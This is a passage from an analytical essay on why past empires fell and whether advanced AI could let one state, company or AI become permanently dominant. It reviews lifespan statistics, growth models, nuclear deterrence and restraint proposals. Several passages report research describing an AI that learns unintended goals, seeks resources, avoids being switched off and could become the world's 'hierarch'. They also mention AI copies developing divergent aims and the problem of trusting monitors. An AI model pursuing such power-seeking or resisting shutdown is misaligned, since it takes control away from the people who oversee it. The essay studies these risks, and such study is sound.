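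Qin collapsed even faster. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, eleven years after he conquered the last rival state. According to Sima Qian, a minister and a eunuch hid his death, forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. Rebellions broke out the next year, and nobles and soldiers restored several of the old kingdoms. The court executed the minister, the eunuch forced the new emperor to commit suicide, and the last Qin ruler surrendered around the end of 207 BC.

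Sima Qian says that the first rebels against Qin were conscripts who had been delayed by rain and faced death for arriving late. He wrote under the Han dynasty, which had reason to make Qin look cruel. Qin laws found in an official's grave in 1975 punished labourers who arrived late with only a reprimand or a fine. Those laws may not have applied to soldiers, so the story could still be true. Qin's demands for labour and troops were certainly heavy, and many of its subjects remembered when their states were independent.

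*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose whether to accept the existing order or rebel. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, because the other factions have so little to lose. This would make Qin's collapse less surprising. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and tested the model by varying its assumptions, so Qin illustrates the model more than it confirms it.

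All four causes were present in the western Roman Empire. Gilpin names the spread of Roman military skills to Germanic peoples as a major factor in its fall. Alaric, whose Goths sacked Rome in 410, had earlier commanded troops for a Roman emperor. Romans also fought each other over the throne. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 emperors were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle.

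Archaeologists have found that farming prospered in many Roman provinces in the fourth century, although Cipolla, whom Gilpin quotes, had written that late Roman taxes drove peasants off the land. The western empire's worst financial damage came later, in 439, when the Vandals took Carthage and with it the west's richest source of taxes. In 444 the government admitted in a law that it could not supply even its existing soldiers. As it lost provinces, it could pay fewer troops to defend the rest, and so it lost more. In 476 Odoacer, an officer in its army, deposed the last emperor in Italy.

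The eastern half of the Roman Empire had similar taxes, yet it lasted until 1453. It had fewer usurpers than the west in these years. The peoples who crossed the Danube and the Rhine also could not easily reach Egypt, Syria or Asia Minor, so the east kept its main sources of revenue. What the two halves had in common therefore cannot explain why the west fell so much earlier.

### How long empires lasted

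Several researchers have looked for patterns in much larger samples. Taagepera measured the areas of states on historical maps and counted how long each stayed above half of its stable maximum size. The median for 78 large states that had run their full course was 130 years, and only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. States that grew slowly tended to last a little longer. He found no trend in duration over 5,000 years, which seems to conflict with Gilpin's belief that rise and decline have sped up in modern times. But Gilpin was partly comparing periods of leadership, which can end long before an empire loses its land.

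By Taagepera's measure, Spain's empire lasted from about the 1630s to the 1810s or 1820s, so the count begins around the time historians see Spain losing its primacy in Europe. In the same data, the Mongol Empire counts as whole until 1310, fifty years after its princes began fighting each other, because the princes still recognised a common overlord in name.

Samuel Arbesman used Taagepera's earlier data in 2011 to ask whether older empires were more likely to fall. The sample was 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years:

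P(lasting at least *t* years) = e^(−*t*/220)

Under this formula, an empire has about a 37 per cent chance of ending within the next century, whether it is 20 years old or 200, and half of all empires end within about 152 years.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and again found that an empire's age did not affect its risk of ending. The empires lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. Their lifespans did not depart significantly from the exponential curve, but Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the curve is right.

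Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Their main sample had 324 premodern states, and a second dataset of 291 gave similar results, according to Resilience, a website that covered the study. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

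The disagreement is mostly about young states, since neither view holds that the risk keeps rising after two centuries. It may come partly from what the researchers count as the end of a state. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the larger dataset behind the study counts mere changes of ruling elite, such as a new dynasty in China, as endings. Even Rome's change from republic to empire can count as one. A rising risk in such data might therefore partly reflect ruling families losing power over time rather than states losing their dominance.

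Short-lived states, such as Qin's empire, which lasted about fifteen years, are another problem. They leave fewer records, and if researchers miss them, young states will look safer than they were. *Cliopatria*, a database of historical borders (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), includes few states that lasted less than fifty years.

The rules for counting successive states as one empire matter just as much. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire of more than a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is counted separately. Taagepera counts two regimes on much the same territory as one empire if the gap between them is less than 30 per cent of the first one's duration. For Qin, that limit is a little over four years. The Han founder became emperor in 202 BC, so Qin and Han are one empire if Qin ended in 206 and two if it ended in 207.

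Each of these samples includes states that were not dominant powers. Ciliberti's includes the Republic of Venice and the Korean Empire, which lasted from 1897 to 1910. The averages therefore describe large or imperial states in general and are a weak guide to how long unopposed power lasts.

### What these endings depended on

Some of these causes arise only because human rulers die and have to be replaced. The Mongol and Qin collapses both began with a ruler's death, and many Roman civil wars were about who should rule next. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911 had an even chance of reigning for another ten years, however long they had already ruled. At that rate, only about 3 per cent of reigns would last fifty years, so every lasting dynasty had to survive many successions. A ruler who never died would avoid this danger but could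 still face internal division, as when the Catalans rebelled in 1640 against a king who had reigned for nineteen years.

Distance and slow communication made division more likely, because governors and princes far from the capital needed their own troops and revenue, which they could use to rebel. *Size and duration of empires* (Taagepera, 1978) connects a jump in the size of empires around 600 BC with better ways of delegating power, and another around AD 1600 with faster communication. But empires with fast communication still broke up, including the British Empire, which had the telegraph, and the Soviet Union, which had telephones.

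A dominant power can be defeated by a rival only if it faces an outsider, or at least someone it does not control. The spread of military technique is dangerous because it can strengthen such rivals. Financial exhaustion depends less on outsiders, because a dominant power has to pay for garrisons even if its only enemy is the local population, though Spain spent most of its money on foreign wars.

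Every empire has had outsiders. The largest, Britain's in 1920, covered 35.5 million of the 133 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, or just over a quarter. A dominant power with no outsiders, no human successors and no distant governors would be unprecedented, so no one could predict how long it would last from the average lifespan of past empires.

In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, growing states annexed about 70 per cent of the others. The remaining 30 per cent collapsed from within because their populations grew until there were too few elite positions. These included all of the largest states, which few rivals were strong enough to invade. The model suggests that an empire can fall without a strong rival, but this finding applies only to agrarian states whose elites compete for a limited number of positions.

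## Could artificial intelligence make one power unopposed?

No empire has ruled the whole world, and the largest empires all eventually shrank or broke up. Some writers on artificial intelligence think a future dominant power could escape both limits with artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would perform most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would be far more capable. In the strongest version of these writers' argument, whoever builds such a system first could overcome every rival and stay dominant indefinitely.

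### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its main terms. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources that would allow its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every field of power, and explicitly requires that the holder be able to sustain that position indefinitely.

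A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's account, that agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A dictatorship, an elected world government or an AI could qualify. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to create a singleton, and states could create one by treaty even if none of them had such an advantage.

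| Term | What it describes | Position of other states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | Shares of resources | Independent, and free to resist | United States in 2000 |
| Hegemony | Control of foreign policy | Self-governing at home | Sparta over Corinth |
| Empire | Control of foreign and domestic policy | No effective sovereignty | Athens over Samos |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Ability to defeat all rivals and stay ahead | Independent only while the holder allows it | None |
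| Singleton | Who makes the final decisions for the whole world | Subordinate, if they still exist | None |

A decisive strategic advantage is therefore irresistible power over every area and every important matter. It can arise in a world that is not unipolar. In the valley from the earlier examples, Avel could force its neighbours to accept its terms because it held the gorge, even though Borro had as many people, soldiers and coins. A medium-sized state with the world's only superintelligence might be in a similar position. A singleton would also end anarchy, because it would be an authority above all states.

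AI could also produce a milder kind of dominance. The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of Oxford and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, described one in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, in an essay published in translation by 虎嗅网, a Chinese business site. They argue that the United States and China are each building an "AI empire", because other countries depend on their chips, models and data centres, and the two governments can cut off access. By Doyle's test, this dependence becomes hegemony or empire only if Washington or Beijing uses it to decide what the other countries do. Neither empire is unopposed, because there are two of them.

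### A state, a company or an AI

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, although most writers assume that a state, usually the United States or China, would hold a decisive strategic advantage. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal warns that a company with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, gain political influence or design new weapons to seize power.

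A company, unlike a state, would have its data centres on the territory of a government it does not control, which could send in the police, pass new laws or cut off the electricity. The company would have to turn its technical lead into physical security before that government intervened. The Pentagon put milder pressure on Anthropic, a leading American AI company, after a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, even though the armed forces were using Anthropic's model in operations against Iran. The English East India Company had its own army and taxed millions of people, but the British government took over its territories in 1858.

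Foreign governments might not distinguish between a company and its home state. Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

The third possibility is that nobody would control the system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a superintelligence could turn international anarchy into hierarchy, but that the AI might itself become the "hierarch". Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for results, and the rewards are imperfect substitutes for what people want, so a system may learn to pursue something else. Whatever it pursues, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so it could harm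 people without being hostile to them.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Such an AI would still be far from ruling the world, and it would face many of the same obstacles as a state. It would also have some advantages, such as the ability to copy itself and promise help to governments with little to lose.

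### The argument in five premises

The case for an AI-enabled unopposed power rests on five premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones:

1. A lead in AI widens, because AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader turns it into economic and military strength before others catch up.
3. This strength removes rivals' means of resistance, above all nuclear retaliation.
4. Rivals do not stop the leader first, by theft, sabotage, preventive attack or coalition.
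5. The leader uses its advantage and can keep it.

If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has about a 33 per cent chance. This is only a rough guide, because some routes to dominance might bypass a premise. For example, a country could gain a great deal from a lead that stayed constant.

### Whether leads widen

AI systems already do much of the engineering in AI companies, and a better system can help design its successor. If each generation speeds up the development of the next, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion, a small early lead could become very large.

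*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The most important quantity is λ, the rate at which an existing gap in AI quality causes itself to widen or narrow. If nothing else changes, the gap, measured in logarithms, halves in about 2.3 years when λ is −0.3 and doubles in about 1.4 years when λ is 0.5.

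The highest value of λ comes from a short calculation:

λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, a rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma sets the speed-up from automating AI research (*m*) at 4, the share of software progress that affects quality (*s*) at one half, and the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy (θ) at one quarter. These values give a λ of about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. There is some evidence for the value of *s*, but θ is an assumption. If rivals copied nearly all of the speed-up, λ would be close to zero or negative.

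Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two economies converged. In the rest, they diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

These shares are a poor guide to how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew λ evenly from the range between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that the gap is self-reinforcing. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases of hundredfold dominance. The remaining 1,500 or so runs produced the other 82, mostly because a richer leader could keep buying more hardware. The model shows how much depends on λ, but it cannot be used to estimate λ. Sytsma therefore describes the results as an exploration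 of possible dynamics, not a forecast.

Current evidence on this premise is mixed. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity in AI chip clusters and China about 15 per cent. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes China's disadvantage to export controls.

Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. If leads in AI were already compounding strongly, America's fivefold advantage in computing power should have left China much further behind. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and CNAS reports that Chinese companies have been releasing increasingly capable ones.

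However, the gap in capability can grow even if the delay stays the same. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a rival that remains six months behind will be twice as far behind in what its systems can do. The American lead in computing power would also matter more if AI researchers became plentiful and the chips to run their experiments became the main constraint.

Experts are split on whether the ability to build advanced AI will remain concentrated. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 350 people with knowledge of AI, security, governance, civil society or law for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026. Respondents predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be in 2035. Forty-six per cent expected it to be concentrated, while 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens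 of states and other actors. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60, so most respondents leaned clearly one way or the other.

"Concentration" in this survey meant two or three actors, so respondents who expected it were not predicting that there would be only one. They also chose between broad futures and did not estimate the size of anyone's lead. More than 60 per cent thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would increase concentration. More than 65 per cent thought that a major open release, or an alliance of poorer countries to share computing power, would reduce it.

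### From better software to greater power

In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, considers how a lead in AI could become a lead in everything else. His argument depends on economic growth that keeps accelerating. Two economies growing at the same steady rate stay the same relative size, but when growth accelerates, the one that is ahead can pull further ahead.

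Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is a year behind. The first doubling of output takes four years, and the next four take two years, one year, six months and three months. When the leader completes its first doubling, its output is about 19 per cent larger than the follower's. When it completes the third, after seven years, its output is twice as large. Nine months later, after two more doublings, it is nearly five times as large, although the follower is still only a year behind.

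If growth then ran into a limit, such as a shortage of energy, the follower could catch up by reaching the same limit a year later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its brief superiority to claim resources that the follower also needed, or to stop the follower from growing.

Growth may also accelerate much less. In a separate simulation, RAND found that adopting AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own, could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points between 2025 and 2045. After 20 years, that economy would be about twice as large as an otherwise identical rival's. The United States had a larger lead over China in 2009, when its economy was about three times the size of China's, and still could not dictate to China.

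Adoption is another obstacle. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials and experts, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could cause a strategic surprise only if armed forces built it into their capabilities. An AI might design a better submarine in an afternoon, but a shipyard would still have to build it and a crew learn to use it.

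Each of the two main competitors also has an advantage in some of the physical requirements. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has abundant power and manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips.

Ferguson and colleagues also cite a case in which a breakthrough helped the leader's rivals. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior to earlier ones that it made Britain's own large fleet obsolete. Germany no longer had to match a century of British shipbuilding and could compete by building the new type. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. The comparison is fair for technologies that rivals can copy within a few years. It would fail if the leader's AI improved faster than others could copy it, which is possible because AI, unlike a battleship,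 might help design its successor.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects several things to limit AI's advantage on the battlefield. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's plan to defeat France in 1940 was brilliant but risky, because Allied generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. A superhuman AI might have found the same plan, but the risk would have remained. In Ukraine, each side has responded to the other's drones with jamming and nets. Combat also destroys equipment quickly, so a country's use of intelligent machines is limited by how fast its factories can replace them.

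These are good reasons to expect delays, but most come from experience with human organisations. An AI that could design and run factories and direct robots might shorten the delays. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Weisiger's argument applies better to a country that has just gained a lead than to one that has had several years to rebuild its industry around it.

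Suppose that one company's AI found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. That knowledge would be valuable to spies. But another company with a similar system might soon find the same weakness, and governments could switch to encryption that didn't have it. The first company could gain more by keeping its discovery secret, at least until others made it too.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, also treats the arrival of AGI and its effect on power as separate questions. Its framework covers ways the United States or China might lose power and influence as well as gain them. This is a sensible correction to the idea that whichever country builds AGI first wins. A country could build it first and still lose influence, for example if the system put millions of its people out of work and caused a political crisis while a rival adopted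 AI more slowly and carefully.

### Disarming a nuclear power

A leader could become much richer than its rivals and still be unable to conquer those with a secure second strike. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might remove this protection. It could find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leader could destroy them, or build a missile defence that let nothing through.

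Pruet and colleagues give an example of how this might happen. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the next ten years would bring a century's worth of advances. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one goes on patrol, the science of detecting them could be far ahead of anything their designers planned for.

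James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A state that feared for its submarines could build decoys, put more missiles on trucks or keep more weapons ready to fire.

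Arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose that an American first strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's 600 or so warheads and that defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest. Three would still get through, and each could destroy much of a city. If both figures rose to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one warhead got through would be about 6 per cent. No military system of this complexity has come close to such performance in war, and nobody could fully test this one beforehand. The attacker would also have to worry about fallout, other nuclear states and the effect on the climate.

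An attacker might avoid some of these problems by disabling the weapons before anyone could fire them, for instance by corrupting the networks that carry launch orders. Weisiger replies that states keep critical systems physically separate from outside networks and that an AI would have no reliable way to cross the gap. Spies have crossed such gaps before, for example with infected memory sticks, but an attacker would need to be sure of success against every launch system at once.

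Rendall and colleagues object more generally to confident predictions of this kind. They say that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine, as viruses once were, without being improbable. They are right, but this shows only that the probability is not zero. Anyone who thinks a disarming strike is likely needs to explain how it would work, and the explanations so far depend on technologies that a rival could see coming and try to counter.

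Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. This makes the third premise the least secure so far. The most plausible way around this problem is for the leader to leave nuclear rivals alone and outgrow them. As Monteiro argued about unipolarity, nuclear weapons protect a state from invasion but not from slow decline. A leader whose economy became 100 times larger than China's could dominate trade, technology and most other countries' policies without invading China. Its lead in power would be unprecedented, though China could still refuse a demand to surrender.

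### What rivals could do first

Rivals would have some time to act before a leader gained this kind of power. The easiest response is to copy the leader's technology. Spying helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb a year or two sooner, and an AI model is in one respect easier to steal, because it is a file. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

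A rival can also learn from a model without stealing the file. In *distillation*, developers train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, in research summarised by CNAS, describe Chinese developers using unauthorised access to American models to make progress that their limited computing power would not otherwise allow. If they are right, a lead is hard to keep while a company sells access to its best models. A leader in a real race for dominance could stop selling access, but it would lose a great deal of income and still have to guard against spies.

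States could also try sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to disable any AI project that seems likely to give one state dominance, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope it would deter states from seeking such dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. After sabotage, unlike after nuclear retaliation, the victim can repair the damage and move its work underground, so rivals would have to keep finding and attacking the project.

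A preventive military attack is more drastic. Stokes has urged American agencies to work out what intelligence findings would justify extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, including strikes on its data centres. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go this far. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and bombing a country over what looks like ordinary computer research would be hard to justify. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation.

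But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes this danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. An attack would not need to be rational, since a state that wrongly believed its rival was about to disarm it might be quick to fire in a crisis.

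Weaker states might form a coalition, though each would have the usual reasons to leave the work to others. Some middle-sized states control chokepoints in chip production. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no other company can yet replace the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea acted together, they could slow even the United States, but all four rely on it for protection to some degree. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026) sets out four scenarios for countries in this position. Segal doubts that they could catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly and continues to require enormous amounts of money, energy and computing power.

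In Sytsma's model, the follower tries to restrict the leader's access to chips, hardware and new learning once the leader's income reaches five times its own. The strongest form of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases in which AI progress did not feed on itself. When progress did feed on itself, the policy worked in only 12 per cent of cases. Starting early raised that to about 25 per cent, but this figure comes from only about 80 cases. The model also leaves out alliances and war. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of progress is plausible, because rivals can slow an economy by cutting off its supplies but have less control over progress inside its data centres.

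History suggests another reason rivals might act late. Qin's neighbours saw it growing for decades but disagreed about whether it was the main danger. AI progress is harder to observe than the conquest of a province, because nobody can count capabilities as they count missiles and companies do not release their strongest models immediately. Rendall and colleagues also find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American talk of a race could provoke one.

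### Using the advantage and keeping it

A leading state that could defeat all the others might decide not to. It might be content with security, or its citizens might object to conquest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should win the AI race and use its lead to build an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the plan assumes that China would not attack first and that an American government would care more about safety than about dominance. They add that an American monopoly could help someone in the United States become a dictator.

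If the leader did try to rule, it would face the problem the United States had in Iraq and Afghanistan. Weisiger argues that the United States did not fail there for lack of military capacity, and that AI might make occupation harder. People who suspected that every friendly message was machine-made propaganda could become more hostile to a foreign ruler, and even clever wording cannot be relied on to make people act against their most important interests.

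AI could change other parts of that problem, however. An occupying power has usually needed local police, officials and informers, who may be disloyal or inefficient. AI systems could watch a population continuously, translate every conversation and administer taxes, and robots might eventually do much of the work of soldiers. Qin needed registers and county officials to control the territory it conquered, whereas a state with such systems could use them as its administrators. This is why Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting AI-supported totalitarian rule reasonable.

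A state could also lose its advantage for internal reasons. Ferguson and colleagues point out that most empires declined because ruling them used up money, consent or the loyalty of their elites. They describe a trilemma in which a great power can afford only two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. Andrew Watt objects that debts in a country's own currency are not a crushing burden for the state that issues it. The trilemma matters more for who can afford the race than for what the winner could do, because a state whose economy was doubling every year would have little trouble paying its debts.

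A dominant power of this kind might escape several of the old causes of decline, since it could do without outsiders and distant governors. It could also avoid successions, but only if an AI ruled. Whoever controlled the AI would be an obvious target for a coup, because a few people with the right passwords might be able to take over the whole system. Separate copies of an AI might also develop different aims. The dominant power could try to prevent both problems with constant monitoring, but it would then have to trust the monitors.

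The permanence of such a power would depend on whether it could prevent internal division for centuries with methods that nobody has yet tried.

### Promising not to use it

Even if a decisive strategic advantage is impossible, fear of one could cause a war. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them (use powerful AI to threaten their survival). They propose a strategy of *restraint*, in which the United States would decide not to trample others even if it easily could, and would show this in advance.

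A simple promise would not be enough. International relations scholars have long studied costly signals, which are believable because a state with other intentions would find them too expensive. One type is "tying hands", in which a government makes public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them. Patell and Guest see two difficulties:

- The *power-shift problem* is that a cost that seems large today may look trivial to a state with overwhelming power. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and break it.
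- The *type-shift problem* is that intentions change. A peaceful president may give way to an aggressive one, and the prospect of dominance may itself make leaders more ambitious.

Reputation also depends on future dealings. A government that expected to control everyone would have less need of their trust.

Patell and Guest therefore consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of only discouraging it. Their proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent models from gaining certain capabilities. They also discuss rules on personnel, the internal use of AI and war powers. More speculative ideas include escrow, defensive "active shields" and systems that automatically degrade. Adversaries would want to verify any of these measures,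 but the United States would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine its most valuable technology. The Baruch Plan failed partly over a similar question about inspection.

Reassuring adversaries is easier if they are uncertain. Suppose the Chinese government sees a 30 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40 per cent chance that it would use it to trample China. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If American restraint halves the last figure, the risk falls to 3 per cent, which might be low enough that war would clearly be the worse option. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance would not have to last forever if China expected to catch up.

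In Ikenberry's account of postwar settlements, the winners accepted limits partly because they expected their lead to shrink. A government that thought its lead would be permanent would lack that motive. The United States would therefore have more reason to make such commitments early, while it still thought it might lose the race, and its rivals would have more reason to believe them.
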